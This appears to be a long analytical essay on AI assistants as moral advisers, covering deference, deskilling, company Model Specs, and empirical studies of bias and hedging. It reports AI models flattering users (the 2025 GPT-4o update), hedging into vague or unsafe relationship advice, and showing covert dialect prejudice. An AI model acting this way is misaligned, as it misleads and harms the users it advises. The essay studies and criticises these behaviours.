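Landes and colleagues conclude that an assistant meant to improve people morally should inspire them rather than act as an authority. They criticise advisers that apply the user's own stated values, such as the one Giubilini and Savulescu proposed, because people already think highly of their own values and may feel that their moral work is done once they have entered them. If such an adviser stopped working, its users would be no better at making moral judgments than before.

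They prefer a Socratic questioner like the one Jon Rueda described, an idea Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020. It might ask the manager what he can learn from a name about how someone will work, and whether he would accept the same treatment abroad. He would have to answer for himself, which would give him practice in several of the abilities on Hills's list. When Nautilus interviewed Rueda in 2023, companies had approached Lara about the idea, but nobody had developed it commercially.

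The design has drawbacks. Landes and colleagues admit that thinking through moral problems is tiring and that having one's inconsistencies exposed can be infuriating. An assistant that simply answers will often be more attractive. Users also have to take the questions seriously, as the biologist would if a colleague trained in statistics asked whether she had run the right tests.

Questions aren't neutral either. Landes and colleagues note that "are you sure you want to order steak?" can work as an instruction. Somebody also decides which questions the assistant asks. If it regularly asks people torn between taking a job abroad and staying near their ageing parents what they want from life, but seldom what they owe their parents, it will lead them toward personal growth without ever recommending it.

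Sliwa's argument raises a more serious problem. She thinks advice is often useful precisely because it ends deliberation. If Tom and Sara keep reflecting, their interest in a cheaper wedding has more chances to sway them, and they may talk themselves out of their friend's advice. A Socratic assistant would encourage the reflection they had good reason to distrust. It might also make someone better at defending a mistake. Howell describes a philosopher, Alastair, who can answer every objection and makes his critics look silly, but whose views rest on one subtle error.

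A plain verdict may therefore be better for a user who is biased or has little time. Questions are more useful to someone who will face similar cases again and has no particular stake in the answer, such as a new manager learning to hire.

### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor fears that people who leave moral problems to technology will gradually lose the ability to handle them, a loss she calls moral deskilling. As Landes and colleagues present her argument, moral judgment takes repeated practice in noticing what matters in a situation, and it weakens without use. They cite evidence that people who constantly use satellite navigation become worse at finding their way. Losing that skill may not matter, since other skills can make up for it, but Vallor thinks nothing could make up for losing the ability to act justly and compassionately without help.

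This makes the habit of deferring more worrying than any single act. Covaci (2019) also focuses on recurrent deference. But the evidence about navigation may not carry over to morals, and another study that Landes and colleagues cite suggests otherwise. Professional players of the board game Go improved after they saw how AI programs played, because the programs gave them new strategies. Those professionals still had to choose their own moves, whereas someone who copies out an assistant's apology to her sister doesn't have to decide what to say.

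The reply that most people inherit their moral views anyway applies here too. A man who used to ask his mother what to do and now asks an assistant has not stopped practising anything. But Howell does not think inheritance is mostly deference. Parents seldom just announce moral facts. They shape what a child wants and feels by encouraging some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour. A child scolded for leaving someone out of a game learns to feel bad about it, but an assistant's answer may not have that effect.

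That favours upbringing over assistants only when the upbringing was good, since the same process can teach a child to feel uneasy around foreigners. Deskilling is therefore a stronger objection for people who now work out moral questions themselves, such as someone who lies awake deciding how to apologise, than for people who have always relied on someone else. The danger may be greater for children. Rueda thinks we should protect them more because they are still developing their autonomy, though he adds that they already use other technologies that shape their preferences.

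### If the default is sometimes wrong

If a default is right, the objection shows that someone who merely accepts it falls short of an ideal, but not that she should have ignored it. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a philosophy blog post, grants that testimony gives knowledge without understanding, but denies that people would understand more if they disregarded reliable testimony. The manager who ignores the assistant will probably reach the wrong verdict and still lack understanding. If he follows the assistant's advice, the applicants get their interviews, and he can learn the reasons later.

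The objection has more force when the default may be wrong, because a person who defers has no means of noticing. Fileva argues that this is the real source of our unease about moral deference. She thinks modern Western societies treat the search for moral truth as a shared job, in which everyone's arguments and intuitions help correct everyone else's, though she allows that some religious and traditional societies divide the work differently. We leave physics to physicists because we expect them to get further without us. But no person or group can reliably see a moral question from every side, and a trusted authority may be selfish or mistaken. Her example is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who spent his life trusting the judgment of a misguided lord and says, looking back, "I can't even say I made my own mistakes."

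Her argument conflicts with Enoch's, because checking every answer can make a person right less often. Suppose an assistant is right on 95 questions out of 100. A user who tests each answer against her judgment spots two of the five mistakes, but wrongly rejects four correct answers. She ends up right 93 times, while a friend who always defers is right 95 times. Enoch's principle therefore favours deferring. But only the first user has noticed any of the assistant's mistakes, and if everyone deferred, all five would go uncorrected.

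Separating what people do from what they believe can partly reconcile the two. Fileva discusses two soldiers in Shakespeare's *Henry V* who obey the king but decline to judge whether his war is just. She thinks they should have judged it and voiced their objections if they found it unjust. A woman who gives up meat on an assistant's advice because the stakes are high can still consider whether the advice is right, as the soldiers would not, and tell her friends that she is not convinced. This takes little effort and gives other people a reason to look at the answer again.

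## Whether companies choose defaults for safety from complaint or for correctness

Someone who accepts an assistant's moral advice on trust also trusts the company that shaped its defaults. Tom and Sara could rely on their friend's view of the wedding costs partly because the friend had nothing to gain from the answer. An AI company does have something to gain, because it wants users to return, business customers to feel comfortable and regulators to leave it alone. An answer can serve all of those aims and still be wrong.

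Critics can make this objection without accusing anyone of dishonesty. Developers keep the kinds of answers that raters like and train away the kinds that lead to bad headlines or lawsuits. If nothing in this process rewards an answer for being correct, the remaining answers will be correct only where the correct answer also pleases raters and keeps the company out of trouble.

The objection does not show that any particular default is wrong. Caracalla's new citizens gained from his decree even if he only wanted their taxes. But given a company's motives, its assistant is likely to err on questions where the best-supported answer would annoy many customers or someone powerful.

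### Raters, reputation, courts and governments

The two replies to the man with the house savings show how ratings could push a default away from the right answer. The ratings come from paid raters, who have never met his girlfriend, or from users like him, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Most of these people will probably prefer the kind reply, whether or not he is selfish.

Training a model on user approval can lead it to break its company's own rules. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 OpenAI update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the company's published guidelines prohibited this. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later attributed the flattery partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

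The best evidence about reputation comes from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version lists three goals, one of which is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by "protecting it from legal and reputational harm" (OpenAI, 2025).

In one of the document's examples, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. OpenAI approves of a reply that lists the advantages of each. It rejects a reply that favours adoption because many shelter animals face euthanasia, saying that the reply's "overly moralistic tone might alienate those considering breeders for valid reasons". The phrase "valid reasons" implies a judgment on the merits, and the approved reply mentions some such reasons, including the need for a service dog. But OpenAI objects to how customers would take the argument for adoption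 and does not identify any mistake in it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that legal and communications staff are among the many who give input on the document. It adds that the three goals are not instructions to the model, though they help settle ambiguous cases. OpenAI also says it intends to train for users' benefit, not for revenue or unhelpful time on the site. These statements don't show how often the communications staff's views prevail.

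The risk of lawsuits encourages companies to be cautious, because a plaintiff has to trace a harm to a reply. If an assistant tells a woman to leave her husband and he then attacks her, her family can point to the advice. If it suggests talking about feelings and she stays for two more miserable years, she hardly has a case. A company lawyer will therefore prefer the second reply, regardless of which is better for her.

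Fear of lawsuits can also push companies toward the right defaults. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A company that fears such cases will try harder to direct suicidal users to help, as doctors would want.

Governments also make demands. Under President Trump's order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", US agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not favour. It covers only government purchases, so a company could sell agencies a separate version, but maintaining two versions costs money.

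Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans systems that use manipulation or deception to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. Openly giving a moral verdict with honest reasons is not manipulation, so the law does not require neutrality. But a company unsure what a court would count as manipulation can avoid the risk by training its assistant to give no verdict. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, also opened inquiries into AI companies.

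None of these authorities checks whether an assistant's moral advice is right, and few people would want them to.

### An owner who changed the answer

Defaults can also change because an owner dislikes them. In July 2025 an X user asked xAI's chatbot Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and its answer was polarisation driven by misinformation. Elon Musk publicly called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. By the next day, according to a New York Times analysis published that September, Grok's answer was low birth rates, which Musk has long worried about.

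Nobody had learned anything new about civilisation overnight. Ranking such threats also depends on what a person thinks is most worth protecting, so the change was as much in a value judgment as in a factual one.

The instruction that led Grok to praise Hitler came in the same month. An owner can evidently change a model's stance quickly but can't always predict what else will change with it. Outsiders know about the birth-rate case because Musk announced his displeasure publicly. If an executive made the same request privately, outsiders would see the changed answer but no explanation.

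### What the companies say they aim at

OpenAI has always asked its models to hold back on moral questions, though its wording has changed. *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a later revision that put more weight on intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions.

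The October 2025 version is more specific. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally set out laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If asked whether slavery should be legal, it should state clearly that slavery is wrong, as it should for other violations of fundamental human rights. It should also avoid false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists, so it can agree that tall people should be allowed to play sports. OpenAI concedes that the model may therefore stay neutral on things some people consider morally wrong, but defends this by saying that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

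In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use judgment where their instructions run out. The new version keeps a strong default of approaching questions objectively. Users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that the model should not infer such a wish from what it thinks they want to hear. The same summary describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

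The new document also addresses how far a model should go in guessing what is good for someone. A model can point out that a user may later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would decide on reflection as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes this passage and judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. A comfortable answer is most likely to differ from a correct one in those cases.

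Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares it to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people with deep moral and political disagreements. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on the most heated ones. If asked for its view, Claude can decline to give it while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. On other questions, Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic".

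Anthropic also worries about convergence. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, so Anthropic wants it to encourage independent thinking. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that its own conduct might cause the company, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight when advising people. Both companies openly list protecting themselves among their aims, along with other aims that would often conflict with that.

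A stated aim is weak evidence of what a model does. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In March 2026 OpenAI gave several reasons for such gaps, including that training can produce behaviour nobody intended.

### Neutral in tone

An assistant can also steer people while sounding neutral. Larson, in *The AI Ethics Illusion*, argues that language models seem open-minded when a user asks about ethical theories because they explain each one fairly. When the same user asks whether to say something harsh to his partner, the model guides him along a path its designers chose, and the earlier openness makes him less likely to notice. A commenter on the essay adds that steering is much harder to catch than a refusal, which people can see and contest.

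*Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) describes two preprints that offer some support. In one, a team that included researchers at Brigham Young University asked 20 models 182 paired questions about moving from one religious position to another and back. The models generally encouraged people to join Catholicism, Sikhism or the Bahá'í Faith and were more cautious about leaving them, but the pattern reversed for atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. In the other, researchers asked 27 models 150 everyday ethical questions and compared the replies with a survey of 1,125 people from 14 religious categories. The models mentioned religion less often than those people expected, especially in advice on grief, marriage, family conflict and addiction.

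A wish to avoid complaints might explain the second result, since leaving religion out seems unlikely to offend. But the survey suggests many customers would have welcomed more of it, so leaving it out for commercial reasons would have been a poor decision. The first result is harder to explain this way, because no company has an obvious interest in making Sikhism sound better than agnosticism. More likely, the models learned the asymmetry from their training text and nobody at the companies looked for it. Companies may not have chosen some defaults at all, whether for safety from complaint or for correctness.

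### Assistants that see the harm and hold back

Van Nuenen's study of relationship advice provides the most detailed evidence of hedging in moral advice. Van Nuenen compared the top-voted comment on each of 11,565 r/relationship_advice posts with replies from four models. The models received only the text of each post, with no instructions, so their replies show their defaults.

One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and had begun timing her grocery trips. The top commenter called this controlling behaviour, told her she did not need his permission to live her life, and advised her to start planning to leave. GPT-4.1-nano called the marriage "a really challenging dynamic" and suggested an open conversation about boundaries, and perhaps couples counselling.

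To measure this difference across all the posts, van Nuenen counted words about leaving, such as "divorce" and "walk away", and words about staying, such as "forgive" and "work through". The leave ratio is the share of these words that are about leaving, so a reply with only leaving words scores 1. He also picked out 153 posts on which at least 70% of the substantial comments leaned toward leaving. Most of these posts involved abuse, infidelity or threats to someone's safety.

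| Source of the advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 posts where the forum agreed on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Top comment on the forum | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Van Nuenen concludes that there is a limit to how directive the models will be, however clear the situation, because the gap between them and the forum is widest where the forum is most certain. The table does not fully support this. On the clear cases, every model's ratio rose by 40% to 70%, and the forum's rose by 50%. On average, the models scored about half as high as the forum in both columns. They seem to respond to clarity about as much as people do, but from a much lower starting point. He also selected the 153 posts by how strongly commenters wrote about leaving, which necessarily raises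 the forum's figure.

Another of his tests avoids that problem by using the models' own judgments. On 891 posts, all four models put the situation in a category that implies harm. Their average leave ratio on these posts was 0.39, against 0.28 on posts that none of them put in such a category. The top comments scored 0.64. So the models' advice changed only a little when they had classed a situation as harmful. Some of those categories are fairly mild, however. A boyfriend's insistence on weekends with his family could count as a violation of boundaries, and many sensible people would suggest talking about that before leaving.

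Van Nuenen also compared phrases that give people permission to act, such as "you can leave", with phrases that only offer sympathy or affirm someone's worth, such as "you deserve better". The forum's comments contained about five permission phrases for each supportive one, while the models' replies contained roughly one for every four. Asking the models to write like forum members had narrowed the gap on break-ups, but it widened this one.

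Counting words is a crude method, because a long reply that recommends leaving but also discusses what to do if she stays will score near the middle. But when human readers checked 50 pairs of replies, they judged that the forum's advice leaned more toward leaving in 76% of the pairs.

Van Nuenen thinks safety training is a plausible cause of the models' caution, but he can't rule out that it comes from averaging many kinds of writing or from the general design of assistants. Some models hedge less than others, which suggests that hedging this heavily isn't commercially necessary. For example, when one woman described a boyfriend who expected her to commute 70 miles to his apartment and to cook and clean for him, DeepSeek's reply ended with "RUN", while GPT-4.1-nano's ended by inviting her to reconsider the relationship.

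### Where the safe answer and the best answer part

The forum's advice may not be the best, so the gap alone does not show that the models were wrong. Specialists are a better comparison for the woman whose husband times her shopping. The National Domestic Violence Hotline in the US advises against couples counselling with an abusive partner. It also recommends a safety plan, because violence often gets worse when a victim tries to leave.

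By that standard, GPT-4.1-nano gave bad advice when it suggested couples counselling, and the forum's exit plan was close to what a specialist would say. But another commenter told a woman whose partner tracked her location to "Leave", which could be dangerous if she did so that evening. An assistant therefore has good reason to be careful about how and when someone leaves, but much less reason to be vague about whether their partner's behaviour is controlling.

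OpenAI's guidance could make this worse. In one of the Spec's examples, a user is no longer sure she likes her boyfriend and asks whether to break up with him. OpenAI approves of a reply that tells her only she can decide and asks when her feelings began to change. That reply is sensible when only her feelings are at stake, but a model that learned from such examples might reply the same way to the monitored wife.

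Suppose a warehouse worker discovers that his manager has locked the fire exits to stop theft, and he asks an assistant what to do. The answer least likely to bring a complaint lists the pros and cons of speaking up, mentions that whistleblowers sometimes suffer retaliation, and suggests a lawyer. All of that is accurate, but people could die if a fire starts, and the best-supported answer is that he should get the doors unlocked today and call the safety regulator if the manager refuses. Suggesting a lawyer without telling him to act quickly can also hurt him, because the main US workplace safety law gives workers only 30 days to complain of retaliation.

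An employer may even be the AI company's customer. OpenAI lets developers who build on its models override many of its defaults. It gives the example of a chatbot instructed to oppose affirmative action, whose users may not know about the instruction. An employer could similarly instruct a staff assistant to send every concern to human resources.

The treatment of farm animals is the hardest of these cases because it is unclear what the best-supported answer is. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 48% thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances and about 45% thought it was not. An assistant that declines to take sides on eating meat therefore represents the debate fairly. It would be less fair to treat every question about farm animals as equally open, since many philosophers who eat meat would still condemn keeping a hen for life in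 a cage too small for her to spread her wings. Most of an assistant's customers buy the products of such farms, so a company that wants to avoid complaints has a reason to make its assistant as neutral about these cages as it is about eating meat.

Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, the model should plainly condemn violations of fundamental human rights, which leaves animals out. It could still condemn the cages if its developers thought there was no valid opposing view, but they are unlikely to think so while most of their customers disagree. The company behind the assistant of 1800 could have followed the same rules in good faith and classed slavery as contested. A rule that permits verdicts only on settled questions keeps a model from condemning a wrong while people still disagree about it.

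### What can be said for cautious defaults

Commercial pressure has probably done considerable moral good. An assistant that insulted customers for their race or religion would lose them, and xAI reversed many of the changes that had led Grok to praise Hitler. This pressure best protects people who buy things or have advocates who can embarrass a company, and does little for prisoners, farm animals and future generations. In a country where most customers share a prejudice, it may push companies to accommodate that prejudice.

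Companies that publish their principles also let outsiders criticise those principles. Mowshowitz could compare the old and new versions of the Model Spec change by change because both are public, and OpenAI has asked people where they disagree with the new balance. Newspaper editors and parish priests seldom write down the moral assumptions behind their advice in such detail. But outsiders can only criticise what the companies publish. The dog example is useful to critics because OpenAI stated its reason, and a company that had learned from the criticism could keep the rule and omit the reason.

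The best defence of neutrality is that it lets users think for themselves. If Hills is right that people should grasp moral reasons for themselves, an assistant does better to set out the considerations and leave the verdict to the user than to announce one. Neutrality need not be cowardly, since few people would call a judge a coward for not sharing views on abortion at work. Widespread neutrality would also give people less reason to fear that assistants will draw everyone toward the same verdicts, because assistants would offer fewer of them.

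This defence works well for euthanasia but badly for the locked fire exits. It also assumes that the assistant sets out the considerations fairly. If models regularly leave religion out of advice on grief, or talk about boundaries more than obligations, the user makes up her own mind from an incomplete or slanted set of considerations.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

A single reply doesn't show whether an assistant is cautious because the evidence is weak or because people might complain. Researchers could test this by asking assistants pairs of questions that are equally well settled but would offend different people. For example, specialists agree about couples counselling with an abuser, and hardly anyone would complain if an assistant repeated their view. If an assistant is plain about counselling but evasive about an equally well-supported claim that would annoy a large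 industry, fear of complaint is the better explanation. Panels of specialists would need to rate the strength of the evidence, since a popular vote on Reddit can't establish it.

Researchers could also track when defaults change by putting the same few hundred moral questions to each assistant every week. If answers shifted soon after a lawsuit, a presidential order or a week of bad headlines, with no new argument or finding on the question, that would suggest the company was responding to pressure. If they shifted after specialists changed their advice, that would suggest the company was trying to get the answer right. Companies release new versions often, though, so a few coincidences in timing would prove little.

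A company's defaults can also be compared across markets. Whether it is wrong to keep a hen in a tiny cage does not depend on whether a consumer in Berlin or a meat company in Iowa is asking. If the same company's assistant gives them different answers, and neither has asked for a particular viewpoint, somebody has probably adjusted the default to suit the customer.

The most direct evidence is inside the companies. Rater guidelines, and the messages in which staff argued over a change, would show whether anyone asked if the new answer was better or only if it was less likely to draw complaints. Courts and regulators can demand these records, and a company could also publish its reason for each change to a moral default, including cases where its lawyers overruled its researchers.

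## Whether the defaults are less prejudiced than people

If the manager who passed over applicants with foreign names asked a leading assistant whether that was fair, it would almost certainly tell him it wasn't. But if he asked it to choose five of ten applicants to interview and it favoured familiar names, he probably wouldn't notice. Commercial pressure helps keep open bigotry out of assistants, but it does much less about this kind of bias because few people would see it and complain.

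Covert prejudice is unequal treatment in response to indirect cues, such as dialect, by a model or person that denies being prejudiced when asked directly. People are prone to it too, so finding it in assistants does not refute the case for convergence. That case depends on assistants treating people more equally than the average person does, which can be tested only by comparing the two.

### The test by dialect

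Sociolinguists use a technique called the matched guise to find prejudices that people won't admit. Listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character. If they think less of a speaker of one dialect, even though nobody has mentioned race or class, the dialect is the likely reason.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique to language models. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into an unfinished sentence about what a person who says it tends to be like, then measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

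The human comparison came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans picked the adjectives that best described various ethnic groups. When asked openly about African Americans, most of the models chose more favourable words than any of the human samples had. When only the dialect indicated race, the models' words were less favourable than the ones people chose in 1933.

The dialect also changed the models' decisions. They associated its speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and seldom with professor or economist. In invented trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When told the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for the dialect and 22.8% for standard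 English.

Post-training seemed to hide the prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words the models openly applied to African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of African American English, it barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The researchers think developers recognise open racism and filter it out, whereas the standard training examples did nothing to teach models to treat African American English and Standard American English alike.

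These results show that the models had a covert prejudice, but not that it was worse than people's. Participants in the adjective studies were asked openly about a named group, and racism became less acceptable to admit over the decades, so their answers are a fair comparison only for the models' open answers. The fair comparison for the covert ones is how people react to the dialect itself, which is also negatively. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners found a Black speaker giving an alibi more criminal and less trustworthy in African American English than in standard English.

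### Whether the effect has lasted

The newest model in that research was the 2023 version of GPT-4, so its results are dated. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three later models rate the same tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. All three gave the African American English versions lower scores for good traits and higher scores for bad ones. The gap was largest for traits such as how articulate the tweet was, at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, and negligible for determination. Some of the gap may reflect a judgment about formality, since a slangy tweet is less polished than its translation, but that explains less well why the models also rated the dialect versions as ruder and less intelligent.

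The gaps grew when the models saw both versions side by side, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Telling two of the models which dialect they were reading widened the gaps further, whereas Hofmann and colleagues saw the reverse when they named the group. Training one model to give both versions the same score narrowed the gap on some traits and widened it on others.

How people treat each other in housing is well recorded. In one experiment, a single speaker telephoned the same landlords in standard, African American and Chicano English. In mostly White areas, he got far fewer appointments when he used either non-standard dialect. A recent audit in Toronto found that Black applicants received positive replies nearly twelve percentage points less often than White ones. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, describe both studies and then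 test ten models that anyone can download. They started with 260 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard American version, and used a language model to add versions in standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin, a widely spoken vernacular that many people look down on as broken English. They presented each statement to the ten models as coming from a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and measured how likely each model was to describe the speaker with words such as "reliable" or "shady".

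The models used more negative words for speakers of African American English and Pidgin, both stigmatised varieties, than for speakers of standard American English. When describing speakers as neighbours, they used "shady" about 74% more readily for African American English and "foreign" about 135% more readily for Pidgin. They used fewer negative words for standard Nigerian English than for standard American English, so they were not simply reacting to signs that the speaker was Nigerian.

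These percentages make the effect sound bigger than it is. Averaged over all the negative words, the difference was 0.18 standard deviations for African American English and 0.12 for Pidgin, only modestly more than the difference between speakers who liked red and speakers who liked blue. Some of the Pidgin difference looks like confusion, because "loud" and "quiet" both became more likely. Abdullah and Orji measured word associations, not whom the models would accept as a tenant, so nobody can compare their result with the Toronto figure to tell who discriminates more.

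Dialect prejudice has therefore persisted beyond the models in which researchers first found it, but the 2026 evidence comes from downloadable models and one small, older OpenAI model. It is unclear whether the leading assistants of late 2026 still have it.

### Paired applications

The best human baselines come from hiring. Researchers send employers fictitious applications that are equivalent except for a detail such as the name, and count who gets called back. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises the two classic American studies. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) reported that applicants with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) reported a gap of 1.6 percentage points in callback rates across about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies.

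Gao and colleagues gave the same kind of test to fourteen models. Each model played a hiring manager and answered yes or no to 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said yes to White names 2.12 points more often, a wider gap than at the large companies. Of the thirteen models released since then, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women. Because it is the only 2023 model in the test, the evidence for a change over time depends heavily on it, though other early audits also found bias against minorities. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one that found models gave systematically worse advice about people with names associated with women and racial minorities.

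*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares models with employers. The researchers had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender and race and whether the candidate reported a disability. Qualifications also varied, so the researchers could estimate how much each characteristic counted among equally qualified candidates. They took the figures for employers from a review of 169 field experiments.

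| Candidates compared, equally qualified | Human employers' positive responses | Post-trained models' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Black rather than White | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled rather than not | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |
| Female rather than male | 4% more | 13% more |

If prejudice means distance from equal treatment, the models are much less prejudiced than employers about race and disability, and more prejudiced about gender. But the result for race depends on which employers the models are compared with. At the large companies that Kline and colleagues studied, Black applicants received only about 9% fewer positive responses than white applicants. The models are just as far from equal treatment, but they favor Black applicants.

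Ten of the models were also available in versions from before post-training, and a candidate's group made little difference to those versions. Post-training made the advantage of Black and female candidates about five times as large and the penalty for disability about two and a half times as large. It also made the models far more sensitive to qualifications. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully public training data. Among its safety examples, conversations that argued for a group's equal standing were 40% rarer for disability than for race.

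The employers in the field experiments inferred race from a name, whereas these models were given it as a label. The difference matters because current models seem to respond very little to names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency medical triage. The applications differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any difference in race or gender.

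Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their method could detect bias. When they planted an artificial bias of 0.5 rank positions in the triage results, the method recovered 0.48, though it could not reliably detect planted biases of 0.1 or less. When shown four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equal every time and, when asked, usually described the request as a fairness test. The researchers therefore disguised the comparison in the main ranking test by mixing applications of different quality. An earlier benchmark on dividing charitable aid, *FairFund-Bench* (2026), had found larger disparities under disguised prompts, but Vohra and Ravikiran did not find that pattern in hiring, loans or triage.

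These results suggest that a model's treatment of someone depends on how explicitly the text identifies their group. Explicit labels bring Black candidates a modest advantage, names make little difference in current models, and dialect brings a penalty in the models tested for it. The pattern is only suggestive because the tests used different models. Researchers tested names on the newest models but dialect mostly on older or smaller ones, so there is the least evidence about the case that would matter most, a leading assistant reading a message in dialect.

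### When the correction overshoots

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to score applicants from 0 to 100 for a loan, a job interview and a flat. The applicants had the same finances or work record and differed in labels for gender, race, age, citizenship and education. White men without degrees scored lowest in all three settings and Black women with degrees highest, with gaps of about 3 to 4 points.

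The title slightly overstates the result, because the gap includes the effect of the degree. In hiring, the degree accounts for about 2.1 of the 3.7 points, race for 1.1 and gender for 0.4. An employer could justify giving some weight to education. It is harder to see why a degree should matter to a landlord if income and references are the same. For the flat, race accounts for 1.6 of the 3.6 points. Chupilkin has no human baseline, so we can't tell from his ratings whether a landlord would have been fairer.

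Whether a default that overshoots equal treatment would improve people's views depends on where they start. An employer who gives Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses would give them about 17% fewer after moving 40% of the way toward the models' 9% advantage for Black applicants, on the logarithmic scale Wang and colleagues use. The same shift would lead an employer who already treated both groups alike to favour Black applicants by about 4%. On gender, an employer with the average 4% preference for women would move to about 8%, further from equal treatment. Someone who thinks candidates' race and gender should make no difference should therefore see the default as an improvement on race for most employers and a loss on gender.

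Others think a fair employer should sometimes favour groups that other employers have shut out, and on that view the tilt toward Black candidates is no mistake. But the models do not follow this principle consistently, because they also penalise disabled applicants, who fare worst with human employers. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found that ten models tended to prefer Black, female and younger applicants, and that post-training had made eight of the ten harder on older ones. This pattern looks more like a result of which groups the training examples happened to cover than of a view about justice. A person who adopted all of it would take on several preferences with no common justification.

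Bone and colleagues also show why an average can mislead. They counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival candidate. The share of applicants shut out rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% afterwards, mainly because the models had come to agree about qualifications. After post-training, 20.1% of applicants marked as older were shut out, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Human discrimination varies a great deal between firms, so an applicant whom one employer rejects unfairly may do better with the next. If every employer drew on similar models, or on views shaped by them, there could be less prejudice on average but fewer employers where applicants could escape the prejudice that remained.

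### From decisions to moral advice

Hiring studies are only a limited guide to prejudice in moral advice. People more often ask an assistant whether they were unfair to a neighbour or owe a friend another chance, and their accounts may mention people's names, ages and ways of talking. A few experiments test situations closer to these.

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) tested 14 models on 100 everyday dilemmas, each with one option that was better for a particular person in the story. Each model first decided without being told the person's gender or race. It then decided again with that information, given either as a label or through a logic puzzle with clues such as "A and C have the same race". Decisions turned against the person 4.4 percentage points more often with the puzzle than with the label, but turned in the person's favour about as often. This held even when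 the model had solved the puzzle correctly.

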